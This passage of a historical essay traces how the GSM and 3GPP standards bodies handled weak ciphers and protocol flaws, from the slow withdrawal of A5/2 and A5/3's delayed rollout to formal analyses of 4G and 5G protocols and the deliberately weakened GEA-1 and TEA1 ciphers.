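|---|---|---|---|
| December 2004 | End the requirement to support A5/2 | 6 | Approved |
| March 2006 | Recommend leaving A5/2 out of new phones | 4 and 5 | Approved |
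| December 2006 | Remove A5/2 from new phones | 99, 4 and 5 | Rejected |
| September 2007 | Prohibit A5/2 in phones | 4 and 5 | Approved |

The plenary approved the rule for the newest release 16 months after publication, and for the older releases 49 months after publication. Most of the delay therefore came from extending the rule to releases that 3GPP had already frozen. Manufacturers could still build phones to those releases, so a change that covered only Release 6 let them keep selling phones with A5/2.

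When SA3 approved the Release 6 change in November 2004, its delegates did not know how it would affect operators that had only A5/2, if there were any. Such operators did not take part in the GSM and 3GPP standards bodies, so they had no delegate to object or to warn that their base stations needed work. This is partly why the delegates reached consensus easily.

Two years later the plenary rejected three requests that Vodafone had drafted and SA3 had agreed. 3GPP's record doesn't include a reason. A note beside one request refers to a document that corrected an editing mistake in the Release 4 text, so the plenary may have objected to the drafting. But the manufacturers were known to be reluctant, so a disagreement over substance is at least as likely. In September 2007 the plenary reworded SA3's next attempt during the meeting and approved it.

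### Who still wanted A5/2

In July 2006, Brookson reported to SA3 that some phone makers were reluctant to remove the cipher because operators, their customers, still used it. The GSMA was still trying to convince these operators, who were mainly in North America, to stop using it.

Welte remarks that this was odd, since American operators should always have been able to get A5/1. The United States and Canada belonged to the Western embargo committee, so the 1993 export policy had allowed them the stronger cipher. The minutes do not explain why North American operators had A5/2 anyway. Welte names the operators and the PTCRB, the body that certifies phones for North American networks, as among the biggest obstacles to removing it. His claim goes further than the minutes he quotes, which do not mention the PTCRB.

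On 25 July 2006 manufacturers met the GSMA in London and pledged to support withdrawing A5/2 by the end of that year. The GSMA's security group then prepared a statement on the deadline, which Osmocom quotes. The group's main concern was that operators would keep demanding phones with A5/2 because they had not upgraded their base stations. Once phones no longer had A5/2, these networks would have to carry calls unencrypted. The GSMA decided that this was better than using A5/2 and that operators therefore had "no valid reason" to insist on the cipher.

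Welte took this as a sign that the GSMA did not regard unencrypted calls as a problem, but the reasoning was sound. SAGE had concluded the year before that A5/2 added no protection beyond what a digital signal and temporary identities already provided, so customers of these networks would lose almost no protection without it. Keeping A5/2 in phones put their owners at risk on every network, including those with better ciphers. The A5/2 networks had also always had to accept unencrypted calls, because the earliest GSM phones had only A5/1 and the unencrypted mode.

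The next part of the statement is harder to defend. Some phones warn users when a call is not encrypted, and there were concerns that this would alarm customers. The GSMA pointed out that operators could turn the warning off through a SIM card setting. This setting kept customers from learning that their calls were unencrypted, though they were the only people outside the industry who might have pressed a slow operator to upgrade.

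The GSMA also backed a plan by the Global Certification Forum to test whether phones had dropped A5/2. This probably had more effect than the pledge in London, because many operators sell only certified phones and a manufacturer whose phone fails the test loses sales.

According to SA3's minutes from February 2007, work was still in progress and operators apparently had to be convinced first. In July the GSMA issued a closure report, available only to its members.

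The withdrawal took eight years from the 1999 warning and four from the August 2003 paper. Welte gives both figures and calls even four years "completely unacceptable". Eight years is the better measure of how well the standards bodies watched their own system, because the industry could have seen in 1999 that A5/2 endangered A5/1. The broken cipher was public by then, and the key-sharing rule was in a specification the industry itself had written. The four-year figure measures the standards bodies' response to an outsider who had spelled out the danger.

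Both counts end too early. The minutes of the July 2007 meeting describe "very good progress" by operators in changing over to A5/1, and describe phones without A5/2 as "emerging". Some networks had therefore not finished, and phones already in use kept A5/2 until their owners replaced them.

### The replacement nobody installed

A5/3 was meant to be the long-term solution. SAGE and 3GPP based it on KASUMI, the cipher underlying 3G encryption, and its specification became public in May 2002. The initial target was for phones and networks to support it by the end of October 2004.

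Almost immediately, in October 2003, SA3 noted that it should review that deadline once the scheme for separate keys was more stable, since it would be better to introduce A5/3 and the keys together than to add the keys later. This was technically sensible, but it made the deadline for a finished cipher depend on an unfinished scheme. In February 2005 Orange had to explain that it did not want to delay A5/3. In the end the separate keys were not introduced, and A5/3 was late.

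In May 2007 the GSMA's security group wrote to SA3 that it was "gravely concerned" to find "virtually no support" for A5/3 five years after publication. Phones built to Release 6 had to include A5/3, but base station makers did not widely offer it. The group asked SA3 to set a clear deadline for network equipment and the suppliers in SA3 to state their plans. It warned that if attackers broke A5/1, the industry would have no other widely used cipher to fall back on.

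A requirement for phones alone could not solve this, because a phone maker gains nothing from a cipher that no network selects and cannot test it properly without a network. Meanwhile, few phones would have used the cipher if operators had upgraded their base stations. That October SA3 agreed to recommend A5/3 in phones built to Releases 4 and 5, and the GSMA said it had received favourable replies about upgrading both phones and networks. In January 2009 the GSMA and the manufacturers were discussing how to test A5/3.

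The tests took place later that year in Switzerland, where ten phones from seven manufacturers used A5/3 on a live network. SA3 heard in November, seven and a half years after the specification came out, that the tests had succeeded.

### A5/1 falls in public

In January 2007 a group of volunteers announced a project to build affordable equipment that could break A5/1. They planned to begin with A5/2 and then put the academic work on A5/1 into practice, and they publicly asked for expertise and money. The GSMA described the project to SA3 that autumn and said it was preparing internal briefings.

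SA3's assessments of the danger in these years are hard to reconcile. In February 2005 SAGE told the group that A5/1 was "rather vulnerable". SA3's minutes from July 2007 record a suggestion that A5/1 was "not breakable for the moment". The speaker may have meant that it could not be broken during a call, which SAGE also believed given the methods of the time, but the minutes do not make this distinction. In February 2008 the GSMA told SA3 to expect a demonstration, perhaps at a hacker conference in March, and said it had guidance ready for operators.

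At the Chaos Communication Congress in Berlin in December 2009, the German cryptographer Karsten Nohl announced that volunteers had done the advance computation needed to break A5/1 in practice. A year later, at the same event, Nohl and Sylvain Munaut demonstrated how to intercept GSM traffic with inexpensive equipment. Academic papers on breaking A5/1 had been available for a decade, so the demonstrations mainly lowered the cost and showed that people without a government's budget could do it.

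With A5/1 broken, Orange's 2004 warning had come true. As Welte pointed out, A5/3 used the same key as A5/1, so attackers could now use A5/1 against A5/3, just as they could once use A5/2 against A5/1. Most operators had not yet begun to use A5/3. Removing the weak cipher was no longer an easy solution, because most of the world's GSM networks depended on A5/1. GSMA's *Security Algorithm Deployment Guidelines* (2026) repeats the 2022 advice to keep A5/1 active, while warning that compromised ciphers can undermine stronger ones on the same device.

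In September 2009, 3GPP approved A5/4, a version of A5/3 with a longer, 128-bit key. A phone can use A5/4 only if it has a 3G-type SIM. According to the GSMA, 3GPP required phones and base stations to support it from 2011.

### Did the industry care?

Welte concludes that manufacturers and operators "have shown no interest in fixing gaping holes". The Osmocom timeline also blames the companies, but accepts that 3GPP's security working groups, and to a lesser extent the GSMA's, were doing what they could.

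But the working groups consisted of those companies' employees. Vodafone's delegates drafted the requests to remove A5/2, Orange's spent well over a year pressing for separate keys, and Siemens wrote the first version of the Release 6 change. At the GSMA, the board of chief executives had approved the removal of A5/2 from network equipment by November 2004. The companies therefore had some interest in fixing the problem. The groups also made mistakes that outside critics had no part in, such as claiming that nobody had attacked A5/1 and assuming that nobody would object to a software update.

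Cost explains the slow adoption of A5/3 better than the slow removal of A5/2. In 2009 the GSMA's security group started a work item to require that network equipment could take new ciphers without new hardware, and that November it discussed making all future updates software-only. This suggests that software updates had not always been enough, so some operators probably had to replace working base stations to get A5/3. Cost does not explain the delay in removing A5/2, because suppliers already sold base stations with A5/1 and phones needed only a software change to disable A5/2.

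The removal of A5/2 was slow largely because an operator that still used the cipher would bear the cost of upgrading, while much of the benefit would go to other operators' customers. The operator's phone suppliers would not risk annoying it to protect people on other networks. These incentives could delay removal even if no company was indifferent to the problem. The GSMA could advise and persuade its members and support a certification test, but it could not order them to upgrade.

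That defence fails for COMP128-1, the original COMP128, which Briceno, Goldberg and Wagner broke in April 1998. Because each operator chooses its own algorithm, replacing COMP128-1 required no change to the standard and no agreement with anyone else. An operator could put a better algorithm on new cards and wait for customers to replace the old ones. In *On the Security of 3GPP Networks* (2000), Michael Walker of Vodafone asked why operators had used an algorithm "so obviously flawed" when the system let them pick the best available.

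In November 2009 the GSMA's security group was only considering a work item on withdrawing COMP128-1, which the group said was still causing problems for many operators. Under its guidelines of January 2026, nearly 28 years after the algorithm was broken, networks and SIM cards must not use COMP128-1, and operators that still have it should phase it out as soon as possible.

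## 1999 to 2025: published ciphers in 3G to 5G, and flaws found by outsiders

In June 1999, a month after outsiders had reconstructed A5/1, SA3's parent group in 3GPP approved SA3's plan for the two algorithms that 3G needed. These were a cipher for calls and data, and an integrity algorithm, which GSM did not have, to detect altered messages.

### What 3G changed

Both algorithms had to be ready by December, and the deadline influenced the plan as much as GSM's history did. According to 3GPP's report, SA3 could adopt an existing algorithm, invite proposals or commission a design. An open call would need at least six months to bring in proposals, and choosing among them with public review could take another year or more. Commissioned experts could produce a design in about four months, so SA3 chose to commission one. The report estimated that evaluating a new design would take at least six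 months, but the plan allowed two or three before publication.

Outsiders could therefore check 3G's algorithms but had no part in choosing them. SA3 also had a commercial motive for publishing. An American committee working on 3G security, TR-45, had asked for open proposals, and SA3 thought it would compete better with open algorithms of its own. The report left open who would be liable if an algorithm failed and somebody lost money.

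Export control was still a constraint. The 33 member countries of the Wassenaar Arrangement, the successor to COCOM, had recently agreed to control exports of encryption with keys longer than 56 bits. SA3 hoped to deal with this by varying the key length, which could have given 3G its own equivalent of A5/2. Governments relaxed the rules around 2000, and 3G got a 128-bit key everywhere, which allows 2⁷⁴ times as many keys as the 54 bits in GSM.

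3G also let phones tell a real network from a false one, which GSM's one-way check did not. In 3G, the SIM and the home operator each keep a counter as well as the shared secret key. The home operator sends the SIM a random number as a challenge, along with the masked value of its counter and a code computed from the number, the counter and the key. The SIM computes the code itself and responds only if the two codes match, which shows that the challenge came from someone who holds the key, and if the counter is higher than the last one it accepted, which shows that the challenge is not a replay. *A Formal Analysis of 5G Authentication* (Basin, Radomirović and colleagues, 2018) explains that 3G needed the counter because its SIMs could not generate good random numbers. 5G SIMs can, but 5G still uses the counter.

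The integrity algorithm protects signalling, the messages that set up and manage a connection. It matters most when the two sides choose a cipher. *LTEInspector* (Hussain, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2018) describes how this works in 4G. The phone sends a list of the ciphers it supports, and the network picks one and repeats the list in a message that carries an integrity code. If someone removed the strong ciphers from the list on its way to the network, the phone will see that the two lists differ. Neither 3G nor 4G originally applied integrity codes to the user's own data.

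### How the ciphers fared

SAGE built the 3G cipher and integrity algorithm on KASUMI, a modified version of the published Japanese cipher MISTY. It also designed MILENAGE, a set of authentication functions for operators that did not want to develop their own. COMP128 had served the same purpose in GSM. MILENAGE uses Rijndael, which the US government chose as its Advanced Encryption Standard (AES) after an open international contest.

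SA3 had noted in 1999 that publication might lead to attacks of only theoretical interest, and such an attack appeared in 2010. The cryptographers Orr Dunkelman, Nathan Keller and Adi Shamir recovered a full 128-bit KASUMI key on a single PC in less than two hours. Their method needs data encrypted under several keys related in a known way. Phone networks do not supply such data, so the result did not expose 3G calls. It was still awkward for SAGE, which had created KASUMI by modifying the cipher MISTY to suit phone hardware. The method did not work on MISTY, so SAGE's changes had made the cipher weaker.

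If KASUMI had been secret, it would have had the same flaw, but SAGE would probably have learned of it much later. By 2010, 3GPP had already reduced its dependence on KASUMI by adding a second cipher, SNOW 3G, to the 3G standard in 2006. For 4G it dropped KASUMI and required phones to support both SNOW 3G and AES. 5G kept both, with the Chinese cipher ZUC as an option. By the end of 2025 nobody had published a practical attack on any of these three ciphers as phone networks use them with 128-bit keys.

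This record is much better than GSM's, but only partly because the ciphers were published. The 3G and 4G ciphers also had longer keys, with no bits set to zero by negotiation, and their designers could draw on another decade of public research.

### Messages a phone has to trust

Researchers then turned from the ciphers to the protocols, the rules for what messages the phone and network exchange and when they act on them. A protocol can be insecure even if its cipher is perfect, for example if a phone acts on a message before it can check who sent it.

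Hussain and colleagues examined how a phone joins a 4G network, how it leaves, and how the network alerts it to an incoming call. They modelled the phone and the core network as two machines that exchange messages over a channel the attacker controls. One program searched for sequences of events that would violate a security goal, and another discarded any sequence that required the attacker to break the encryption. They found 10 new attacks and 9 known ones, and reproduced 8 of the new ones on a test network that cost $3,900. In the most notable attack, someone without valid credentials could make the network record a victim's phone in the wrong place, which could give a criminal a false alibi.

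The method can miss flaws, and it depends on how well the researchers understood the text. Hussain and colleagues complained that 3GPP's specifications are often ambiguous and have no formal version precise enough for a program to check. A follow-up paper, *5GReasoner* (Hussain, Echeverria and colleagues, 2019), applied a similar approach to six 5G protocols and found 11 design weaknesses, plus five more that 5G had inherited from 4G.

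Such flaws pass from one generation to the next partly because a phone and a network share no session key until they have authenticated each other. Before then, the phone has to act on some messages it cannot check, such as broadcasts that describe a nearby base station or replies that refuse it service. Networks could sign these messages, but a phone would then need the public keys of every operator in the world. According to *Security and Protocol Exploit Analysis of the 5G Specifications* (2018), managing so many keys is not feasible, and disagreements among governments and operators would probably prevent worldwide adoption.

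The most recent large study, *CellSecInspector* (Xie, Zhao and colleagues, 2026; first circulated in December 2025), used an AI language model to read the specifications. The model turned each relevant sentence into a record of a starting state, a condition, an action and an end state. The system then linked these records into chains so that it could follow a procedure from one clause to another. At each step, it checked whether an attacker could violate any of nine general security properties by dropping, altering, inserting or replaying a message. The researchers reviewed the results and kept only those that came from the standard itself and that, where equipment allowed, they could reproduce.

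| Specification | Possible flaws reported | Confirmed |
|---|---|---|
| 5G signalling with the core network | 90 | 18 |
| 4G signalling with the core network | 62 | 15 |
| 5G radio signalling | 161 | 12 |
| 5G system architecture (one section) | 36 | 1 |
| Internet-based calling (one section) | 8 | 1 |

The researchers confirmed 47 of 357 possible flaws. Four occur in both 4G and 5G, which leaves 43 distinct flaws, and 36 of these were already known. Many of the rest were repeats of the same underlying flaw, depended on how a manufacturer had built its product, or involved features that the researchers could not yet test on any network, so not all of them were false alarms. Experts still have to do much of the work, and the computing is slow. Linking the records for the 5G core signalling specification alone took about 60 days.

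All seven new flaws were still in the latest versions of the specifications when the researchers submitted their paper. One affects phones with two SIM cards. The 5G specifications are written as if these phones can listen for calls on both cards, but most models have a single radio for the two, so activity on one can make the other unreachable. Another flaw arises because 3GPP deliberately allows some of the messages that set up emergency calls to go unprotected, so that phones without a valid subscription can still call for help. A fix that blocked genuine emergency calls would be worse than the flaw.

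The 36 known flaws may be more telling, because many had stayed in the specifications for years after researchers published them. Xie and colleagues had collected the flaws from earlier studies, at least one of them from 2013, and their system found all 36 in versions of the specifications from 2021 and 2022.

### 5G authentication, checked before launch

According to Basin and colleagues, 3GPP's analysts checked its 3G authentication protocol by writing a short proof by hand, but only for a simplified version in which the counters on the SIM and at the home operator always agreed. In practice the counters can differ, for instance when a message goes missing, and the protocol has a procedure for resynchronising them. In 2012 researchers found that an attacker could use the error messages from real phones to recognise and track a particular subscriber, a flaw caused by the part of the protocol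 that the proof had left out.

For 5G, Basin and colleagues modelled the whole protocol, including the counters, and worked out its security goals from 722 pages of text in four documents. They then used Tamarin, a program that tries to prove that a property holds against an attacker who controls the radio link. If the property does not hold, the program can produce a counterexample. They gave it 124 statements to prove or refute, to find the fewest assumptions under which each goal holds. Tamarin took about five hours to check them, but writing the strategies that guided it took several person-months.

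The study found that the standard omitted some security goals. 3GPP had not required the phone and the network to agree on the session key, although the protocol's main purpose is to establish that key. The standard did include other goals, but the protocol met them only under assumptions that the text left out.

3GPP had introduced one of the weaknesses only in March 2018, three months before it published the final text. In the previous draft, the home operator sent the subscriber's identity to the visited network together with the authentication challenge, but in the new draft it sent the identity later. As far as the researchers knew, the purpose was to stop a dishonest network from learning the identity of a subscriber who was not there. But a network handling two sessions at once could now match one subscriber's key with another's identity, and the wrong person might be billed. Basin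 and colleagues proposed either a small addition to the final message or a requirement that the link between operators keep sessions apart, which they thought 3GPP needed to state for other reasons.

The protocol also improved on 4G. A 5G phone can encrypt its subscriber's permanent identity before sending it, which defeats the devices that collected identities from older phones. A visited network can no longer request authentication for a subscriber who is not connected to it. However, the tracking problem from 2012 remained, because 3GPP aimed to protect privacy only against attackers who listen but do not transmit. That assumption was reasonable when base stations were expensive, but by 2018 researchers had built 4G base stations from freely available software and hardware. As late as July 2025, *Active Attack Resilience in 5G* (2025) proposed a new version of the protocol to resist attackers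 who transmit, and it cites at least six earlier academic redesigns.

Cremers and Dehnel-Wild (2019), in *Component-Based Formal Analysis of 5G-AKA*, modelled the home operator as two separate components, as the 5G specification does. They found another way sessions could become confused, this time inside the home operator's network. An attacker might have been able to use a network in another subscriber's name, but not to decrypt that subscriber's calls. They could not say how practical the attack was, because no 5G networks were available to test.

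Cremers and Dehnel-Wild reported the problem to SA3 before 5G was in use. Most replies were supportive, but some SA3 members argued that the standard did not have to guarantee security here, since vendors could add their own safeguards. The researchers disagreed, arguing that a company could follow the specification correctly and still build an insecure network. Security experts at a global carrier helped them write a change request and submitted it for them. SA3 accepted that the confusion could arise. It asked another 3GPP group, CT4, whether anything already prevented it, and included a second carrier's version of the fix with the question. The final text of June 2018 still did not include a fix.

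Their analysis also implied that if an operator complied with interception law by letting the police read one of the internal links, the police would also be able to impersonate a network to its subscribers. 3GPP's document on methods for 5G interception was then little more than an outline, so nobody could tell whether operators would give the police access this way.

### Flaws in the change requests

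Companies in 3GPP also find flaws and record them in public change requests. In 2022 Chen, Tang and colleagues, in *Seeing the Forest for the Trees*, used machine learning to search 414,488 change requests for those about security. Even experts find these hard to recognise, because a request can describe a security flaw as an inconsistency or an unclear sentence. Starting from a small set of labelled examples, the system identified 1,270 with high confidence, or about three in every thousand, though the true number is probably higher.

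The researchers found that public change requests can help attackers. A request reveals a flaw as soon as a company submits it, which can be long before 3GPP corrects the specification and manufacturers update their products. The longest such gap was 11 years. Some vulnerabilities researchers had recently reported were related to change requests from years earlier, so people inside 3GPP had documented at least part of the problem first. Counting published attacks therefore overstates both the role of outsiders in finding flaws and the speed of the industry's response.

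Chen and colleagues saw no sign that the number of security-related requests was falling, and recommended that 3GPP handle them more responsibly. 3GPP could keep such requests confidential until products have the fix, but any of the hundreds of companies in the discussions could leak them. Confidentiality would also remove part of the record that lets outsiders judge how well 3GPP maintains its standards.

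### User data without integrity protection

Encryption alone does not stop someone from altering a message. In 4G, changing the encrypted data changes the decrypted data in a predictable way, so an attacker who can guess part of a message may be able to alter it without knowing the key. An integrity code would expose the change, but 4G had one only for signalling. Adding a code to every packet of user data would have used radio capacity and processing power, which is probably why 3GPP left it out.

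In June 2018 David Rupprecht and colleagues, most of them at Ruhr University Bochum, published the consequences. In a laboratory, they altered a phone's encrypted requests for website addresses, which could send the phone to a false site. The attack needed specialised equipment near the victim. The researchers told the GSMA before publishing.

3GPP was already partly addressing the problem in 5G. The draft that Cremers and Dehnel-Wild studied, which predated the March 2018 version, required phones to support integrity protection for user data but made the use of integrity protection mandatory only for signalling. Release 15, the first 5G release, kept that distinction and let phones comply by protecting user data at 64 kilobits a second. That is enough for a voice call or a simple sensor but far too slow for ordinary internet use. The chips for the first 5G phones may not have been able to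 protect data any faster.

Release 16, which 3GPP completed in 2020, required phones to support integrity protection at full speed. Release 17 added integrity protection as an option for 4G in 2022. These changes came about two years after publication for 5G phones and about four years after for 4G. In both generations, the operator still decides whether to use the protection for ordinary data, and phones built to Release 15 remain in use.

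This was quick compared with A5/2, partly because a new generation was due anyway and 3GPP did not have to take anything away from operators. But 3GPP made the strongest version mandatory only after the first 5G phones went on sale. If Release 15 had required full speed, every 5G phone would have supported it, although the first models might have arrived later or cost more.

### The GSMA's disclosure programme

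Rupprecht and colleagues reported their finding through the coordinated vulnerability disclosure programme that the GSMA had started in 2017. The programme covers flaws in open standards and in technology used by much of the mobile industry.

When a researcher reports a flaw, the GSMA decides whether the report is within scope and consults a panel of industry experts on the flaw's impact and possible fixes. It can then warn its members, write to 3GPP if the specification needs to change, and agree with the researcher on when to publish. Researchers whose work it accepts can appear in its Mobile Security Research Hall of Fame.

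The 63 reports up to September 2022 average about one a month, but the total is a poor measure of results. Xie and colleagues discuss one weakness that the GSMA had filed as case 29. Under certain conditions, a network that receives a registration request may disconnect a subscriber's existing connection before checking who sent the request. Their system still found the weakness in a version of the 5G specification published in 2022.

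The GSMA cannot force anyone to fix a flaw or stop a researcher from publishing it. Its influence comes from its contacts with nearly all the companies involved, which a university group would struggle to reach one by one. The arrangement's weakness is that the experts who assess a flaw often work for companies that would have to pay for the fix.

Some researchers think the GSMA's assessments are too mild. The 5GReasoner team point out in Kinsell's Purdue University article, *Researchers Have Identified 11 New Vulnerabilities in 5G*, that the GSMA called their attacks low impact but still listed the work in its Hall of Fame. These judgments are compatible, since research can be valuable even if the attacks are difficult to carry out. Syed Rafiul Hussain, who led the work, was most worried about attackers learning users' locations, and warned that fixing one flaw would not be enough because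 many others expose location.

Yongdae Kim's *Cellular Security Research* describes a clearer case of misjudgment. Kim's group in South Korea had shown that an attacker could overwrite the unprotected messages that a base station broadcasts. The GSMA first responded that the finding was only of academic interest. The GSMA was right that the problem was hard to exploit, but SA3 evidently thought it was more than academic. SA3 discussed the finding at a meeting in 2019, and papers on the problem came up at nine more meetings up to 2022. According to Kim, technical problems still kept SA3 from protecting these messages in 5G.

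Kim's experience also suggests that much disclosure happens outside the programme. Kim's group has reported several hundred flaws in phones and networks, many of them directly to manufacturers and operators. After it found ways to attack internet-based calling on 4G networks, none of the American operators acknowledged the flaws, but they later fixed them quietly, without the case number that a formal programme would have assigned.

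### What publication made possible

All of these studies depended on specifications that anyone can download. Briceno and Goldberg had to reconstruct the A5 ciphers before analysing them, whereas Basin and colleagues could start by reading the specifications. They could also compare two drafts to find the version in which a weakness appeared. Once they had a model, they could test a proposed change in hours. The people who made the March 2018 change apparently did not run such a test.

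The industry also helped. Huawei's research centre in Singapore supported Basin and colleagues' work, and two carriers proposed a fix for the flaw Cremers and Dehnel-Wild found, though they had no obligation to. Korean operators let Kim's group test their 4G equipment, and the group found 51 vulnerabilities, 36 of them new. People inside 3GPP found some flaws at the same time as outsiders. When the CellSecInspector system flagged a mismatch in how phones and satellite networks plan for gaps in coverage, the researchers found that Samsung had already submitted a change request about it. They thought Samsung's correction did not fully solve the problem.

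Findings by outsiders changed 5G's design, though slowly. In 2012 Kim's group showed that 2G and 3G networks often kept a phone's temporary identity unchanged, so an attacker could tell whether a particular person was nearby. The 3GPP papers that Kim lists on this work date from 2017. In 4G, networks could replace the identity but did not have to make the new one unpredictable, and 20 of the 28 operators the group examined left part of it fixed. 5G requires an unpredictable replacement each time the identity is exposed. Kim adds that measurements in South Korea and a report on China show that some 5G networks do not comply.

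However, researchers did not publish the tracking flaw in the 3G authentication protocol until 2012, although anyone could have read the protocol from about 2000. Basin and colleagues described their 2018 model as the first faithful one of any protocol in that family. Publication had removed one barrier to outside review, but others contributed to the delay. Checking programs could not handle the counters and some of the mathematics until shortly before 2018. Hussain and colleagues point to other obstacles, such as closed equipment and laws against transmitting on operators' frequencies.

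Kim argues that 3GPP never changes a generation's standard once it has set it, so design flaws stay for good. This fits much of the record fairly well, because removing a flaw from a working generation affects equipment already in use, but it is too strong, since 3GPP did add an option to protect user data in 4G. A new generation offers a chance to leave flaws out, so Kim's group has been compiling a list of the known design flaws in 4G and 5G, with possible fixes, for 3GPP to consider in its 6G studies.

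## 2021 to 2025: two more weakened ciphers come to light

Publishing the 3G ciphers did not strengthen the secret ones that ETSI had already put into service. Two of these were GEA-1, which encrypted mobile data on GSM networks, and TEA1, which encrypted radio traffic for railways, power companies and some police forces. SAGE designed both in the 1990s. Outsiders published weaknesses in GEA-1 in 2021 and in TEA1 in 2023, and ETSI then confirmed that export controls had limited the strength of both.

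### What the designers had to deliver

General Packet Radio Service (GPRS) added data to GSM and gave many people their first mobile internet connection in the early 2000s. Beierle, Derbez and colleagues (2021), in *Cryptanalysis of the GPRS Encryption Algorithms GEA-1 and GEA-2*, trace the history of its cipher GEA-1 through a 1998 ETSI report. Six organisations spent 429 working days on GEA-1, or about 20 person-months, compared with just under 16 person-months for A5/2. The brief required a 64-bit key and a cipher that was "generally exportable taking into account current export restrictions", and as strong as the designers could make it within that limit. SAGE's evaluators concluded that GEA-1 was generally exportable and protected GPRS adequately against eavesdropping.

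The report did not give a figure for the strength that export rules allowed, so Beierle and colleagues looked for one in French law. Until the late 1990s, anyone who wanted to use, supply, import or export encryption in France needed the prime minister's authorisation, and the government did not publish its criteria. A 1998 decree exempted products if an attacker could find the key in at most 2⁴⁰ trials, which is the strength of a 40-bit key and also the strength of GEA-1.

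The match suggests a connection, but the 40-bit exemption covered only use and import, not export. The same decree exempted ordinary mobile phones, including their export, without mentioning key length. Its exemption for base stations did not cover export, so a French company selling GPRS base stations abroad still needed permission, and nothing in the decree guaranteed that a 40-bit cipher would get it. The 40-bit figure probably came from a wider convention. According to 38C3's *TETRA Algorithm set B* (2024), the summary of a talk at a hacker congress in Germany, 40 bits was the most that companies could freely export when SAGE designed the TETRA ciphers.

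TETRA (Terrestrial Trunked Radio) is a standard for professional radios that ETSI adopted in 1995. Midnight Blue, the Dutch security consultancy that exposed its flaws, calls it the most widely used police radio system outside the United States. Armies, ports, airports and electricity companies also use it. SAGE designed four ciphers for TETRA, each with a nominal 80-bit key. TEA2 was for emergency services in Europe and TEA3 for emergency services elsewhere. TEA1 and TEA4 were for commercial customers and restricted exports, although hardly anyone adopted TEA4.

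The fullest official account of TEA1 comes from the journalist Kim Zetter's July 2023 interview with Brian Murgatroyd, who chairs the ETSI committee responsible for TETRA, published as *Interview with the ETSI Standards Organization That Created TETRA "Backdoor"*. Murgatroyd said SAGE had designed TEA1 in the early 1990s to meet export rules, with "some assistance from some government authorities", and that some of SAGE's members then belonged to governments. He said the group writing the TETRA standard had no part in the design and learned about the shortened key only when SAGE delivered the cipher. His account is second-hand, since all this happened before his time.

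Cees Jansen, who helped develop the ciphers at Philips, gave a slightly different account in Crypto Museum's *TETRA:BURST* (2023). He said the short key was simply an ETSI requirement. If the group writing the standard did not set that requirement, it must have come from inside SAGE or the governments SAGE consulted. Neither man said who chose 32 bits.

### Who knew, and how outsiders found out

ETSI released the TETRA ciphers only under a confidentiality agreement. According to *All cops are broadcasting* (Meijer, Bokslag and Wetzels, 2023), a company had to be a genuine maker of TETRA equipment, limit copying of the documents and protect its radios against reverse engineering. ETSI kept a register of the companies it approved.

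Every company on that register could see how short TEA1's key really was. Jansen said the designers had not hidden the reduction. Governments knew as well. Gert Roelofsen, who had sat on ETSI's expert group for the Dutch telephone company KPN, told the newspaper De Volkskrant in 2023 that the government had known of the weakness for 30 years. Hackaday's *Did TETRA Have a Backdoor Hidden in Encrypted Police and Military Radios* (2023) cites a leaked American diplomatic cable from 2006 that described the encryption of Italian TETRA equipment bound for Iran as "less than 40-bits".

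In 2011 Karsten Nohl, who had announced the practical break of A5/1 two years earlier, and Luca Melette reported that they had reverse engineered GEA-1 and its successor, GEA-2. They broke GEA-1 on stage in less than 15 minutes but did not publish the details, so academics could not check the result or explain why the cipher was so weak. An anonymous source later gave both ciphers to Beierle and colleagues, who confirmed that the ciphers were genuine by testing them with commercial phones. Their paper appeared in June 2021, 23 years after SAGE finished the design of GEA-1.

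Midnight Blue began studying TETRA in January 2021 with a grant from NLnet, a Dutch foundation that was distributing European Commission money. The researchers recovered three of the four ciphers from the software of a Motorola radio. They found that TEA1's 80-bit key had an effective length of 32 bits, so an ordinary laptop could find a key in about a minute. They also found four flaws in other parts of TETRA's security.

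In December 2021 the researchers informed the Dutch government's National Cyber Security Centre, whose guidelines allow six months for hardware flaws. Disclosure in this case took more than a year and a half. NLnet's *TETRA Radio For Critical Comms Is Vulnerable, Researchers Show* (2023) attributes the delay to the importance of the networks and the difficulty of making repairs and tracing everyone who sold or used the equipment. The firm went public on 24 July 2023 and released the technical details on 9 August. It chose the date partly to reach owners nobody had managed to contact privately.

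After extracting the ciphers, Midnight Blue's researchers learned that a team at Ruhr University Bochum, the university that led the GEA-1 study, had received TEA1 and TEA2 from an anonymous source. The Bochum team had found the same weakness in TEA1 as Midnight Blue but did not plan to publish it.

### Telling a deliberate weakness from a mistake

Midnight Blue found a step in the TEA1 cipher that has no purpose except to shorten the key, which left little doubt that the cipher was weakened deliberately. It was harder to tell whether GEA-1 was weakened deliberately, because its weakness came from the way several ordinary-looking parts interacted. Beierle and colleagues had to ask whether careless designers could have produced the same weakness by accident.

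The researchers made a million variants of GEA-1 by keeping its structure and replacing some of its fixed components with randomly chosen ones of the same kind. They then measured how many bits of strength each variant lost through the flaw they had found. The real GEA-1 lost 24 bits, which cut its strength from 64 bits to 40. Nearly all the variants lost four bits or fewer, and none came close to 24.

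Ruhr-Universität Bochum's *A backdoor in mobile phone encryption from the 90s still exists* (2021) compares the odds of this happening by chance to those of picking all six German lottery numbers twice in a row, or about one in 200 trillion. A million trials cannot measure a probability that small, so the comparison presumably extrapolates from how quickly large losses become rare. Even odds of one in a million would make an accident implausible.

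The experiment could not identify who had wanted the weakness or why. It also assumed that innocent designers would have picked their components more or less at random, though they might have had reasons to prefer certain ones. But an ETSI spokesperson confirmed to Vice that ETSI had followed export control regulations "that limited the strength of GEA-1".

Beierle and colleagues also examined GEA-2 and found no sign of the same trick. Charles Brookson had written in 2001 that GEA-2 came about a year after GEA-1 and that looser export rules made the improvement possible. Beierle's team could still break GEA-2 with about as much work as trying every 45-bit key, although an attacker would have to know far more of the victim's traffic in advance than with GEA-1. GEA-2 seems to have been designed in good faith, but it was much weaker than its 64-bit key implied. Open review might have caught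 the weakness before phones shipped with the cipher.

### ETSI's defence of TEA1

Murgatroyd and an ETSI spokeswoman defended TEA1 to Zetter, saying that export law had required a weak cipher, that TEA1 had been strong enough for its time, and that the companies selling the radios knew about the short key and could have told their customers.

The export argument is the strongest. Murgatroyd said a cipher with a real 80-bit key would not have been exportable, and that ETSI would have preferred the strongest key possible. He cited western European companies that had been refused permission to sell TEA3 abroad and had to supply TEA1 instead. If SAGE had insisted on full strength, many foreign customers might have had no encryption from European suppliers.

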